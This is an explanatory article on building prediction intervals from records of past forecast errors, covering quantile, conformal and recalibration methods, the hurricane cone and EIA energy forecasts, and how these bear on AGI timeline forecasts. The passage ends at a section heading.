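# Prediction intervals built from past forecast errors, and what they do to AGI timelines

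## Forecast intervals, past errors and the question about AGI dates

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability, such as 80%. Forecasters put one around their best guess to show how far off it may be. One way to set the interval's width is to use the errors of comparable past forecasts, regardless of how sure the forecaster feels. Statisticians developed this method for economic data around 1970, and the US National Hurricane Center uses it to draw the cone on its storm maps. The method can also be applied to a more speculative forecast, the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all intellectual work at least as well as people. If past forecasts about AI have missed by a lot, that could be a reason to expect AGI sooner, to expect it later, or only to be less sure of the date.

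### The terms in one example

Every Monday a baker orders flour for Saturday, so must guess how many loaves customers will buy that day. The guess, say 120, is a point forecast, and the five days between the guess and the outcome are the lead time. On Saturday evening the baker can calculate the forecast error, which is the actual value minus the forecast. If the bakery sold 127 loaves, the error is +7. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) uses the same sign convention. A positive error means that the outcome was higher than forecast or, for a date, later.

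Suppose the baker's errors from ten Saturdays, from lowest to highest, are −14, −9, −6, −3, −1, +2, +4, +7, +11 and +19. A quantile is a point in such an ordered list below which a given share of the errors lie. A tenth lie below the 10% quantile, and half lie below the 50% quantile, or median. Removing the lowest and highest errors leaves the middle eight, which run from −9 to +11. Adding each of these limits to a forecast of 120 loaves gives a range of 111 to 131.

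Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, and nominal coverage is the share the forecaster said would fall inside them. The range of 111 to 131 loaves has a real coverage below 80%, even though it allows for eight of the ten past errors. Those ten errors mark out eleven gaps, counting the open stretch at each end, and if next Saturday is like the others, its error is equally likely to land in any of them. Only seven of the gaps lie between −9 and +11, and 7/11 is 64%. The whole range from −14 to +19 contains nine gaps, or 82%. With only ten past errors, the better 80% interval is therefore 106 to 139 loaves.

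### Where the width comes from

The baker could also have got a width from a formula. A statistician would fit a model to the sales figures (for instance, that each Saturday's sales are a fixed fraction of the last Saturday's plus random noise) and derive from it how large the errors ought to be. The usual formula, as Chatfield gives it, is

x̂(h) ± z √Var[e(h)]

Here x̂(h) is the point forecast h steps ahead, Var[e(h)] is the model's variance for the error at that lead time, and z is a multiplier from the normal distribution (1.28 for an 80% interval, 1.96 for a 95% interval). The formula is correct if the model is right, the forecast is unbiased and the errors are normally distributed.

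The baker could also set an 80% interval by feel, such as 120 loaves, give or take five. That interval would have contained the actual number on four of the ten Saturdays on record. Much of the uncertainty around AGI dates also comes from personal judgment, because expert surveys and forecasting platforms collect the probabilities that people state.

The remaining source is the record of errors. A new forecasting model has no record, and in 1971 Williams and Goodman published a way to make one. Their data, as Chatfield describes them, were monthly counts of business telephone lines in service. They split the series in two, fitted a model to the earlier part, forecast the later part and kept the errors. Then they moved one month from the later part to the earlier, refitted the model and forecast again, repeating this to the end of the data. Every error was out-of-sample, meaning it came from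 a month the model had not seen when it made the forecast. For the interval around the next forecast, they used the quantiles of the collected errors. This required no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which mattered because the errors looked more like a lopsided gamma distribution than a normal one.

The idea was slow to catch on. Gardner (1988), in *A Simple Method of Computing Prediction Intervals for Time Series Forecasts*, called the procedure so tedious that nobody seemed to have reported using it since. Computers have removed that objection, and Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, found the method in growing use. They call the result an empirical prediction interval, which is a point forecast plus chosen quantiles of past out-of-sample errors. They note that the point forecast can come from a model or from an expert's judgment, which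 matters for AGI because nearly every AGI forecast involves judgment. The method requires a record of earlier forecasts and how they turned out.

Hurricane forecasters have such a record. The National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone* describes how the 2026 cone is built from circles around each point on a storm's forecast track. Each circle is just large enough to hold two-thirds of the official forecast errors at that lead time from 2021 to 2025. In the Atlantic, the radius is 25 nautical miles at 12 hours, 95 at three days and 200 at five days. The circles are the same size for erratic and predictable storms because their width depends only on past errors, as Henson (2026) explains in *Check out the brand-new hurricane 'cone of uncertainty' graphics arriving this season*. The cone shrinks as forecasts improve, and this year's Atlantic version is about 4–8%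 smaller than last year's (National Hurricane Center, 2026).

Forecasters size the cone so that the centre of the storm should leave it about a third of the time, but Henson cites a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians in which nearly half thought the cone showed every possible track.

### Why formulas and feelings give narrow intervals

Gardner checked the normal formula on 111 series from the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods whose results appeared in 1982. The width of the intervals depended on how well a model fitted the earlier data. Intervals meant to contain 90% of later observations contained 72.9%, and those meant to contain 95% contained 79.1%. In his R-bloggers post *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports a similar shortfall for another family of models, whose 95% intervals covered between 71% and 87% of observations.

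Part of the trouble is that the formula measures error on data the model has already seen. The analyst chooses the model and its parameters to fit those data, so the model fits them better than it will forecast new data. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) covers all 1,001 series in the contest. About the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals on the data used for fitting, but far more did in real forecasting. Chatfield reports a similar gap for neural networks fitted to a well-known set of airline data. The standard deviation of their errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the data used for fitting, and the ratio was higher for the more complicated networks.

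The model may also be the wrong one. Chatfield retells an example in which a statistician, Draper, compared the 1990 forecasts of ten econometric models of the oil price, all using data up to 1980. The forecasts often differed widely, and none of the models' intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total variance came from uncertainty about the future given the chosen model. The standard formula for a prediction interval includes only that 20%.

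The world can also change suddenly, as in Chatfield's examples of the 1973 oil crisis and the 1990 Gulf war, each of which shifted many economic series at once. Gardner shows the same thing on a small scale with a quarterly series whose trend changed drastically just after the forecasts began. Three of the next eight quarters fell within the normal 95% intervals. Error records have this problem too, because errors from before the change reflect conditions that no longer hold. Chatfield thinks that no method of computing intervals is likely to work after a sudden structural change. For that reason, and for simplicity, Chatfield still prefers the formula when one is available, with 80% or 90% intervals instead of 95% and with its assumptions explained to the user.

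Prediction intervals from formulas and models sometimes match or exceed their nominal coverage. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), the 80% and 95% intervals from three models of birth rates came close to their nominal coverage on average. Coverage varied across populations, though. One model's 95% intervals held every observation in 57% of populations and fewer than 80% of observations in 6%. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), the AI weather models' intervals mostly covered too few outcomes, but NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals covered too many when the target coverage was below 90%.

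Stated confidence has a worse record, at least on general knowledge. When psychologists ask people for 90% intervals around quantities such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the right answer less than half the time, according to a review by Moore and Healy. Professional economic forecasters do better over short periods. On average, their stated uncertainty matched the size of their errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not further ahead, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics.

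Language models show the same overconfidence. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions taken from news reports, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended, and the models could search older news articles before replying. Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was lowest for large numbers, with most models covering more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

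In a side test on three of the models, Qin and Andriushchenko asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The models widened their ranges as the target rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the target. These are no longer the strongest models. Newer versions' ranges generally contained the true value more often than those of older versions from the same company, so current models may come closer to 90%.

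### Bias and spread

Low coverage can come from an interval that is too narrow or from a biased forecast. The baker's ten errors add up to +10, an average of +1 loaf, so the forecasts have little bias. The baker's only mistake in promising "give or take five" was making the interval too narrow. If every error were 10 loaves higher, the errors would run from −4 to +29. Their range would still be 33 loaves, but their average would be +11, and the baker would regularly run out of bread. Raising the forecast of 120 by about 11 would correct this bias better than widening the interval around it.

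Lee and Scholtes express this algebraically. Let the outcome be Y = μ + u, where μ is a constant and u is random noise with mean zero and variance σᵤ². The forecaster guesses μ + b, where b varies across forecasts with mean b̄ and variance σ_b². The error, actual minus forecast, is u − b, and its average is −b̄. If the guesses and the noise are independent, the error's variance is σᵤ² + σ_b², which is larger than the variance of the noise alone. The forecaster can use the average error, which measures the bias, to shift the centre of the interval, and the variance of the errors to set its width.

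A forecaster's intervals can be too narrow even when the forecasts have almost no bias. *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), a notice in *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*, describes a study of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. The study found that the economists reported 53% confidence in their forecasts but were right 23% of the time. It also found little sign of optimism in their errors, so moving the forecasts up or down would have helped little, and the economists needed wider intervals instead.

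A forecaster has to keep the sign of each error to tell errors that lean one way from errors that fall on both sides. The standard hurricane cone omits the sign, since each circle is based only on the distance between the forecast position and the actual one. A forecaster who always predicted slower storms than occurred could produce the same circles as one whose predictions were too slow and too fast equally often. The National Hurricane Center is testing a second cone that separates errors along the track, where a storm runs ahead of the forecast or behind it, from errors to the left or right.

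### The question for AGI

Correcting a date forecast for bias moves its median, the date by which the event is as likely as not, while correcting only for the size of past errors widens the interval around that median. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives a median of 2036 for AGI, with an 80% interval from 2030 to 2050. If comparable forecasts showed no bias but missed by 50% more than their authors expected, the correction stretches the interval by half on each side of the median. The median stays at 2036 and the interval becomes 2027 to 2057, so very early and very late dates both gain probability. If the misses were instead no larger than expected, but events typically came three years earlier than forecast, the median moves to 2033 and the interval to 2027–2047. Both corrections put the early end at 2027, but their late ends are ten years apart.

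A prediction interval built from past errors needs a record of those errors, and AGI forecasts have none. They cannot yet be scored directly because AGI, as defined here, has not arrived. Forecasts whose dates have passed were too early, but nobody can say by how much, and the rest may prove too early or too late.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. It uses a looser definition of AGI, systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also shows how much the wording matters, citing a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is far larger than most corrections for past error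 would be, so a forecaster has to choose one definition before correcting anything. The past errors have to come from forecasts of other things that have already resolved, such as benchmark scores and narrower AI milestones.

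## Building an interval from a record of past errors

Williams and Goodman gave their model one more month of data at every step. Lee and Scholtes instead kept the amount of data constant and worked out when the resulting intervals have the right coverage. Suppose the baker has sales records for 120 Saturdays and wants an 80% interval for each of the next ten Saturdays. Lee and Scholtes's procedure then goes as follows.

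1. Choose a forecasting method and a window, here 30 Saturdays.
2. Go back to Saturday 30. Using only Saturdays 1 to 30, forecast each of the next ten.
3. Subtract each forecast from the actual sales, and file the error under its lead time, from one week to ten.
4. Move forward a week, so that the window covers Saturdays 2 to 31, and forecast again. Repeat until the sales figures run out.
5. Forecast the coming Saturdays from the latest 30. To each forecast, add the chosen quantiles of the errors at the same lead time.

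With n observations and a window of w, this produces n − w − τ + 1 errors at a lead time of τ. The baker gets 90 errors at one week and 81 at ten weeks. A longer window makes each forecast more accurate but leaves fewer errors. Lee and Scholtes found that windows of 20 to 30 worked well for 120 observations.

The last step has two versions. The first assumes that the errors at each lead time follow a normal distribution:

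ŷ + ē ± z·s

Here ŷ is the new point forecast, ē is the average past error at that lead time, s is the standard deviation of those errors, and z is the multiplier from the normal distribution, 1.28 for an 80% interval. As before, the average error corrects for bias and the spread of the errors sets the width.

The second version uses ranked errors, as Williams and Goodman did. For k errors and a nominal coverage of c, the two that it adds to the forecast are in positions

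⌊k(1 − c)/2⌋ + 1 and ⌊k(1 + c)/2⌋ + 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 90 errors and 80% coverage, these are the 10th and the 82nd.

The two versions can give noticeably different intervals. With the ten errors from −14 to +19 and a forecast of 120 loaves, the normal version gives 109 to 133 and the ranked version gives 111 to 139. The ranked version allows for the long upper tail, but its upper limit depends on the error from a single unusual Saturday.

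### What the coverage guarantee needs

Lee and Scholtes prove that if the data are stationary and ergodic, the quantiles of the past errors approach the true quantiles as the record grows, and the intervals have the right coverage on average. The theorem holds however good or bad the forecasts are, so they can come from a biased model, a model of the wrong kind or a person's judgment. A worse method produces larger errors and so a wider interval.

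A series is stationary if shifting it in time doesn't change its statistics. Formally, for any length m and any shift s, the values (Z₁, …, Zₘ) have the same joint distribution as (Z₁₊ₛ, …, Zₘ₊ₛ). Sales that fluctuate around 120 loaves can be stationary, but sales that grow by 5% a year are not. The baker could often fix this by forecasting the change from week to week, and Lee and Scholtes say that forecasters should remove trends and seasonal patterns before they collect errors. A series is ergodic if one long record of it eventually shows the whole range of its behaviour.

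The proof also treats the forecasting method as a fixed rule that turns the last w observations into a forecast. A person fits that description only if the same recent history would always lead them to the same forecast. An expert who grows more cautious or adopts a new theory starts to make different kinds of errors. Stationarity is therefore a strong assumption for AI, where both the technology and the forecasters' ideas keep changing. A record of judgment also grows only as real forecasts come due. The baker can rerun a model on old sales figures but cannot fairly re-forecast a Saturday whose sales they remember.

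The window has to stay the same size. If it grew, the model would estimate its parameters from more and more data, so later forecasts would be better than earlier ones, and the early errors would overstate how wrong the newest forecast is likely to be. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2023) use a fixed window for a similar reason in *Uncertainty Intervals for Prediction Errors in Time Series Forecasting*. They write that with a growing window, it is hard to give any estimate of prediction error a clear statistical meaning, even for stationary data.

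Intervals can have the right coverage on average but the wrong coverage for a particular kind of day. The error quantiles mix ordinary Saturdays with holiday weekends, so the interval has the same width for both. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A method whose intervals always contain the right answer for A and never for B has exactly 90% coverage.

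Flu forecasts are a real example of this problem. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, note that some forecasters predict too little change from one week to the next. Their forecasts are then too low while a season is building and too high after the peak. A record that pooled both phases could show an average error near zero, even though the forecasts were biased in each.

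Lee and Scholtes call this the method's major limitation. Their intervals are right for present conditions if the forecasts are unbiased given those conditions, but forecasts like that require a correct model, and the method was meant to work without one.

### Tests on 120 observations

Lee and Scholtes tested the method on simulated series, whose true behaviour they knew. In one experiment each value was 0.85 times the previous value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. They generated 1,000 series of 120 observations, built 80% intervals from windows of 30, and checked each interval against 1,000 simulated futures. To test the effect of bias, they added 1 to every forecast, making it too high by one standard deviation of the noise. The table shows the percentage of outcomes inside the intervals.

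| Steps ahead | Formula | Past errors, normal version | Past errors, ranked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 79 | 78 |
| 3 | 68 | 78 | 77 |
| 5 | 69 | 77 | 76 |
| 10 | 69 | 75 | 74 |

The 59% is about what a one-unit bias should produce. The formula's interval extends 1.28 on each side of a centre that is 1 too high, so it runs from 0.28 below the true centre to 2.28 above it. A normal curve has 60% of its area in that range. The past errors average about −1, so adding them to the forecast moves the interval back down.

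At ten steps, even the intervals from past errors contained only 74–75% of outcomes, mainly because 120 observations provide little information about ten-step errors. Two consecutive ten-step forecasts share nine of their ten steps, so they tend to miss in the same direction, and 81 such errors carry far less information than 81 independent ones. Bias was not the cause, since the same intervals contained 73–74% of outcomes when the forecasts came from the correct model without the added 1. Lee and Scholtes recommend at least 120 observations for forecasts of up to ten steps.

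The formula could also make intervals too wide. When Lee and Scholtes forecast a stationary series with a random walk, a model in which changes accumulate forever, the formula's 80% intervals contained 92% of outcomes at ten steps. When they made the opposite mistake and fitted a stationary model to a random walk, the formula's intervals contained only 67%. The intervals from past errors contained 76–77% in the first case and 71–73% in the second. The second case breaks the stationarity condition, so although the method still did better than the formula there, it fell well short of 80%.

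They then tried the method on monthly inflation-adjusted exchange rates between the dollar and nine other currencies. One month ahead, the ranked version's 80% intervals contained between 76% and 84% of outcomes, depending on the currency. For comparison, they also built intervals without a forecast, using quantiles of the past exchange rates themselves, and these contained between 38% and 68%. Exchange rates drift, so past levels are a poor guide to next month's rate, but the size of one-month forecast errors is much steadier. A further test, which also checks whether outcomes outside the interval come in runs, rejected the intervals built from past errors in a few cases, as one would expect of intervals that ignore present conditions.

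### How many errors the tails need

Few people have a record of 90 resolved forecasts at the same lead time. The smallest workable number follows from a condition called exchangeability. The errors E₁, …, Eₙ are exchangeable, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the term, if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution, so that their order carries no information. Independent errors from one distribution are exchangeable. Stationary errors need not be exchangeable, because a large error may tend to follow another large one, and shuffling the list would destroy that pattern. Errors that grow from year to year are neither stationary nor exchangeable, because the newest is likely to be the largest.

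Exchangeability is what justified counting gaps between the baker's ten errors. If n past errors and the next one are exchangeable and no two are equal, the next error is equally likely to hold any rank among them, a result that *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) treats as the common basis of several statistical methods. The chance that it lies inside the range of the past errors is therefore

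1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

For a 90% interval this gives n = 19, since 18/20 is 90%. An 80% interval takes 9 errors, a 95% interval takes 39 and a 98% interval takes 99. These numbers apply to each lead time separately. A forecaster who wants a 90% interval for something ten years away needs 19 resolved ten-year forecasts, unless they assume how errors at shorter lead times scale up.

With the minimum number of errors, the interval also depends on only two of them, the highest and the lowest, so one unusually large error can double its width. With 99 errors, a 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th. Four errors lie beyond each limit, so a single extreme error has little effect on the width. Neither record shows how far outside the interval an outcome might fall.

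The 90% is an average over all the records a forecaster might have ended up with, so the coverage from any one record can be higher or lower, and it varies more when the record is short. Angelopoulos and Bates give a formula for this variation when the errors are independent. For 19 errors and a 90% interval, the true coverage follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has an average of 0.9. About one record in twelve would produce an interval with less than 80% coverage, and the forecaster would have no way of knowing whether theirs was one of them. With 1,000 errors, the coverage is typically between 88% and 92%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares records of 1,000 and 100 cases in a simulation, and concludes that at 100 the average is no longer a useful guide to the coverage a particular user will get.

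### Conformal prediction

The rank argument is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others began developing in the 1990s. Machine-learning researchers now use it to put error bounds on the output of models whose workings they do not understand. In the simplest version, the user picks a score that is larger for worse forecasts, such as the absolute error, and calculates it for n past cases that the model did not train on. For an interval with a nominal coverage of 1 − α, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The interval contains every outcome whose score would be no larger than this one.

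The baker's ten errors, without their signs, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 19. For an 80% interval, 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, which rounds up to 9, and the ninth score is 14. The interval is 120 ± 14 loaves, or 106 to 134. If the errors are exchangeable, its coverage is 9/11, or 82%. In general the coverage, averaged over possible records, satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit requires that no scores are tied. This holds for any record length, any forecasting method and any distribution of errors. Lee and Scholtes's theorem, by comparison, promises the right coverage only as the record becomes very long. Their ranking rule picks the 2nd and 10th of the baker's ten errors, and by the rank argument that interval has a coverage of 8/11, or 73%. The two results rest on different conditions, though, because stationary errors can depend on one another in ways that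 exchangeability rules out.

Dropping the sign reduces the number of errors needed. A 90% conformal interval of this kind takes only 9, because the method estimates one tail where the range method estimates two. But it also forces the interval to be symmetric. In *Conformal Prediction Interval Estimations*, Kath and Ziel (2019) found that the method worked well for electricity prices, but they list the symmetry among its drawbacks because it suits errors that are about as large in both directions. Delays are rarely like that, because a project due in two years can run ten years late but cannot finish ten years early. They also warn against using the method on series with strong structural breaks and note that a few outliers can dominate a short record.

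Conformal prediction can use a forecaster's own sense of uncertainty. Suppose the baker writes down a margin each week, wider before a holiday and narrower in February. The score can then be the size of the error divided by that week's margin. If the score in the required position is 2.8, the baker multiplies every margin by 2.8, so ±5 loaves becomes ±14 and ±8 becomes about ±22. The coverage guarantee is unchanged, but the intervals now vary with conditions, which is useful if the baker can tell which weeks are harder to predict. Another version extends both ends of a stated interval by the same number of loaves instead of multiplying its width. Either version narrows the stated intervals if they were too wide.

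### When the record is short or covers many lead times

A forecaster who wants a 95% interval but has only 15 errors must assume something about the tails. Gardner assumed only that the variance is finite and used Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/ε² of the probability lies more than ε standard deviations from the mean. Setting 1/ε² to 5% gives a multiplier of 4.47, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. For a 90% interval, the multiplier is 3.16, compared with 1.64. Gardner ran the fitted model through the old data once per lead time to calculate a standard deviation for each, then applied these multipliers.

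On the 111 M-competition series where normal 95% intervals had contained only 79.1% of later observations, the 95% Chebyshev intervals contained 95.8% and the 90% intervals contained 90.8%. Results on the full set of 1,001 series were similar. The close match is partly luck. Gardner measured errors on data the model had already been fitted to, which made the standard deviations too small, while Chebyshev's inequality is too cautious for most distributions. These effects roughly cancelled out, and Gardner admits that they might not on other data. The method failed on series with fewer than 20 observations to fit, where the 95% intervals contained 82.7% of later observations.

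Gardner's later review of the field, *Exponential Smoothing*, reports Chatfield's criticisms that the intervals often stay the same width as the lead time grows and are sometimes too wide to be useful in practice.

Taylor and Bunn (1999), in *Quantile regression approach to generating prediction intervals*, found a way to use errors from all lead times together. Quantile regression fits a line that leaves a chosen share of the points below it, whereas ordinary regression fits the average. For the 90% quantile, a point above the line gets nine times the penalty of a point the same distance below it, so the line with the lowest total penalty has about a tenth of the points above it. Taylor and Bunn fitted such curves to a model's errors, with lead time as the explanatory variable. A forecaster can then read the limits for any lead time off the curves, without needing a full set of errors at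 each one. The method doesn't require normally distributed errors, but it does require an assumption about how errors change with lead time, which Taylor and Bunn took from the theoretical formulas. They reported encouraging results on simulated and real series, although their errors, like Gardner's, came from the data used to fit the model.

### Relabelling stated percentiles

Forecasters of AGI often give several percentiles, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. A record of past forecasts in this form shows where each outcome fell within the forecaster's distribution, and a later user can use it to relabel the percentiles. If 20% of past outcomes fell below the forecaster's 10th percentile, the forecaster's new 10th percentile should be relabeled as the 20th.

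Suppose the baker has been writing down percentiles for 40 Saturdays. The second column below shows the results, and the last column shows the baker's forecast for next Saturday.

| Stated percentile | Past outcomes at or below it, out of 40 | New percentile | Next Saturday's loaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 4 | 10th | 103 |
| 10th | 8 | 20th | 110 |
| 25th | 14 | 35th | 115 |
| 50th | 20 | 50th | 120 |
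| 75th | 26 | 65th | 126 |
| 90th | 32 | 80th | 133 |
| 97th | 36 | 90th | 142 |

The baker's stated 80% interval is 110 to 133 loaves. On past Saturdays, the baker's stated 80% intervals contained 24 of 40 outcomes, so 110 to 133 is really a 60% interval. After relabelling, the 80% interval runs from 103 to 142. The median stays at 120 because half of the past outcomes fell below the stated medians.

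Rumack and colleagues write the general rule as F\*(y) = G(F(y)). F(y) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome of y or less. G(p) is the share of past outcomes that fell at or below the stated p-quantile. For 110 loaves, F is 0.10 and G(0.10) is 0.20, so the corrected probability of selling 110 loaves or fewer is 20%.

Relabelling corrects bias as well as width. If 28 of the 40 outcomes had fallen below the stated median, 120 loaves would have become the 70th percentile and the new median would have been lower. A user who doubts that the bias will continue would have to remove the bias correction by hand.

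The method depends on the tails of the forecaster's distribution. The baker's new 80% interval runs from the stated 3rd percentile to the stated 97th, so it could not have been built if the baker had written down only the 10th to the 90th. Each new limit is also based on only four past outcomes. And if a forecaster gives zero probability to some range of outcomes, relabelling the percentiles cannot make that probability positive.

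*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) describes how to use the same kind of record to diagnose problems with forecasts. If the forecasts are well calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the stated distribution. Outcomes pile up at both ends if the distributions are too narrow, in the middle if they are too wide, and towards one end if they are biased.

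Averaging several people's forecasts, as many summaries of expert opinion do, can produce a distribution that is too wide. Its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Wu and Griffin cite a 2004 proof by Stephen Hora that such an average is miscalibrated even if every person in it is well calibrated, and later work showing that it is generally too wide. Relabelling would narrow the distribution for a group of well-calibrated people. But real experts are often overconfident, which makes the distribution narrower, so we can only tell which effect is larger by checking the record of past errors.

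Rumack and colleagues tested relabelling on 27 flu forecasting systems over nine US seasons. They corrected each season's forecasts using only forecasts from other seasons made within three weeks of the same point in the season, because bias changes around the peak. Raw counts are unreliable when there are few past forecasts, so they blended three corrections: the raw counts, a smooth curve with two parameters, and no correction. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Almost all the systems improved at forecasting one to four weeks ahead, and about three-quarters improved at forecasting the start of the season and the timing and height of its peak. Each region has only one start and one peak per season, so the record for those forecasts contains far fewer separate outcomes.

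Wu and Griffin point out that a correction fitted once to a whole record removes only the average miscalibration. If a forecaster was overconfident for ten years and has since become too cautious, the correction is wrong for both periods. Their own method updates the correction after every outcome, and they tested it on forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation. With it, outcomes generally fell more evenly across the forecast percentiles, but accuracy improved mainly where the forecasts had been badly calibrated to start with. A simpler scheme by Gibbs and Candès widens the next interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. This keeps long-run coverage on target even when conditions change, but it requires a steady supply of outcomes.

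## Widening an interval or also moving its centre

Relabelling a forecaster's percentiles corrects for bias whether or not the user expects it to continue. With raw errors, the user must either keep the average past error, which moves the centre of the interval, or subtract it first, which leaves the forecast in the centre and changes only the width.

In the earlier case, the baker's forecasts run low, with errors of −4, +1, +4, +7, +9, +12, +14, +17, +21 and +29 and an average of +11. Adding the lowest and highest errors to a forecast of 120 loaves gives an interval of 116 to 149. If the baker first subtracts 11 from every error, the errors run from −15 to +18 and the interval becomes 105 to 138, which is still 33 loaves wide.

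Either choice can go wrong. If the bias continues and the next ten errors match the last ten, intervals that leave out the average will contain eight of the ten outcomes, with both misses on the high side. If the baker has fixed the problem and errors now scatter just as widely around zero, intervals that include the average will contain seven of the ten, with all three misses on the low side.

When errors are stationary, past and future errors have the same average, so in theory it is better to keep the average error. Keeping it worked well in Lee and Scholtes's simulation because the bias they built in never changed. In practice, the bias may change because forecasters notice their mistakes or because the conditions that caused the mistakes end.

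### A test on US energy forecasts

Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested both choices on forecasts from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* gives a central projection, called the reference case, and some alternative scenarios, but no probabilities. Kaack and colleagues took 18 quantities from it, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. They built distributions of errors from the years 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009, for which the EIA had not updated its scenarios. They measured errors in percent, except for prices, where they used differences of logarithms so that a price twice the forecast counts as much as a price half the forecast.

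They compared four ways of putting a distribution around the reference case:

- the ranked past errors as they stand, which moves the median by the median past error
- the same ranked errors after subtracting their median
- a normal distribution centred on the forecast, with the standard deviation of the past errors
- a normal distribution centred on the forecast, with a standard deviation taken from the quantity's own history. For a five-year forecast, this is the spread of all its past five-year changes.

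To score them, Kaack and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution with the single outcome that followed:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the probability that the forecast gives to a value of x or less, y is the outcome, and 1{x ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at y and score zero. The score also has a form that is easier to work out by hand:

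CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. The second gives credit for spread, which stops the score from always favouring the narrowest forecast. Suppose the baker sells 127 loaves. The table shows the score for four forecasts centred on 120, each giving equal chances to the values listed.

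| Forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|
| 120 | 7.0 |
| 119, 120 or 121 | 6.6 |
| 110, 120 or 130 | 4.6 |
| 90, 120 or 150 | 9.0 |

A lower score is better. The point forecast's score is its absolute error, 7 loaves. A realistic spread improves on that, and a spread that is far too wide does worse than no spread. Because the score is in the units of the forecast, it is useful mainly for comparing methods on the same quantity. Kaack and colleagues averaged the score over lead times of two to nine years and expressed it relative to that of the EIA's own scenarios.

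| Distribution around the reference case | Centre | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread of past errors | Forecast | 9 |
| Ranked errors, median subtracted | Forecast | 4 |
| Normal, spread of past changes | Forecast | 3 |
| Ranked errors as they stand | Moved by past bias | 2 |

For 16 of the 18 quantities, then, the best method did not move the centre. A simpler comparison of point forecasts gave the same split. Kaack and colleagues shifted each of the EIA's reference cases by the median past error and checked whether this brought it closer to the outcome. It did so only for coal production and residential energy consumption.

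Moving an interval's centre to correct for past errors can make a forecast worse, as happened with electricity sales. The EIA greatly underestimated sales in the 1990s, so a user who relied on that record would have raised later forecasts. Sales then stopped growing, and over the test years the EIA's forecasts did worse than repeating the latest figure. Coal price forecasts were too high for a long period and then too low for another. Their errors therefore form two separate clusters, and the average error describes neither period.

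Where the bias did last, moving the centre helped a lot. For coal production, the uncentred errors scored 12.7% better than the next-best method, the largest winning margin for any of the 18 quantities. For residential energy, the margin was 7.2%. Most of the other margins were small. The two normal distributions scored within 1% of each other on natural gas consumption and on the nominal price of natural gas, and adding one year of data reversed their order on both. The results are stronger evidence against moving the centre by default than for any one way of setting the width.

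The test is also small, with eleven forecasts at the shortest lead times and five at nine years, and long forecasts made in successive years cover mostly the same events. Part of the bias may come from the EIA's rules, since the reference case assumes that current laws stay in place. Kaack and colleagues treat it as a best estimate anyway, as many users do. They acknowledge that both the energy system and the way the EIA forecasts it can change, so their ranking might not hold in future.

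Their evidence for widening is much stronger. On average, the range between the EIA's highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of outcomes. The EIA never claimed a particular coverage for that range, and its scenarios typically change only one or a few assumptions at a time, so they vary less than actual outcomes do. But the range would have badly misled readers who took it as a guide to uncertainty. The normal distribution based on past errors scored significantly better than the scenarios for every quantity, while the uncentred errors did so for only six.

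### Errors that keep their size but change direction

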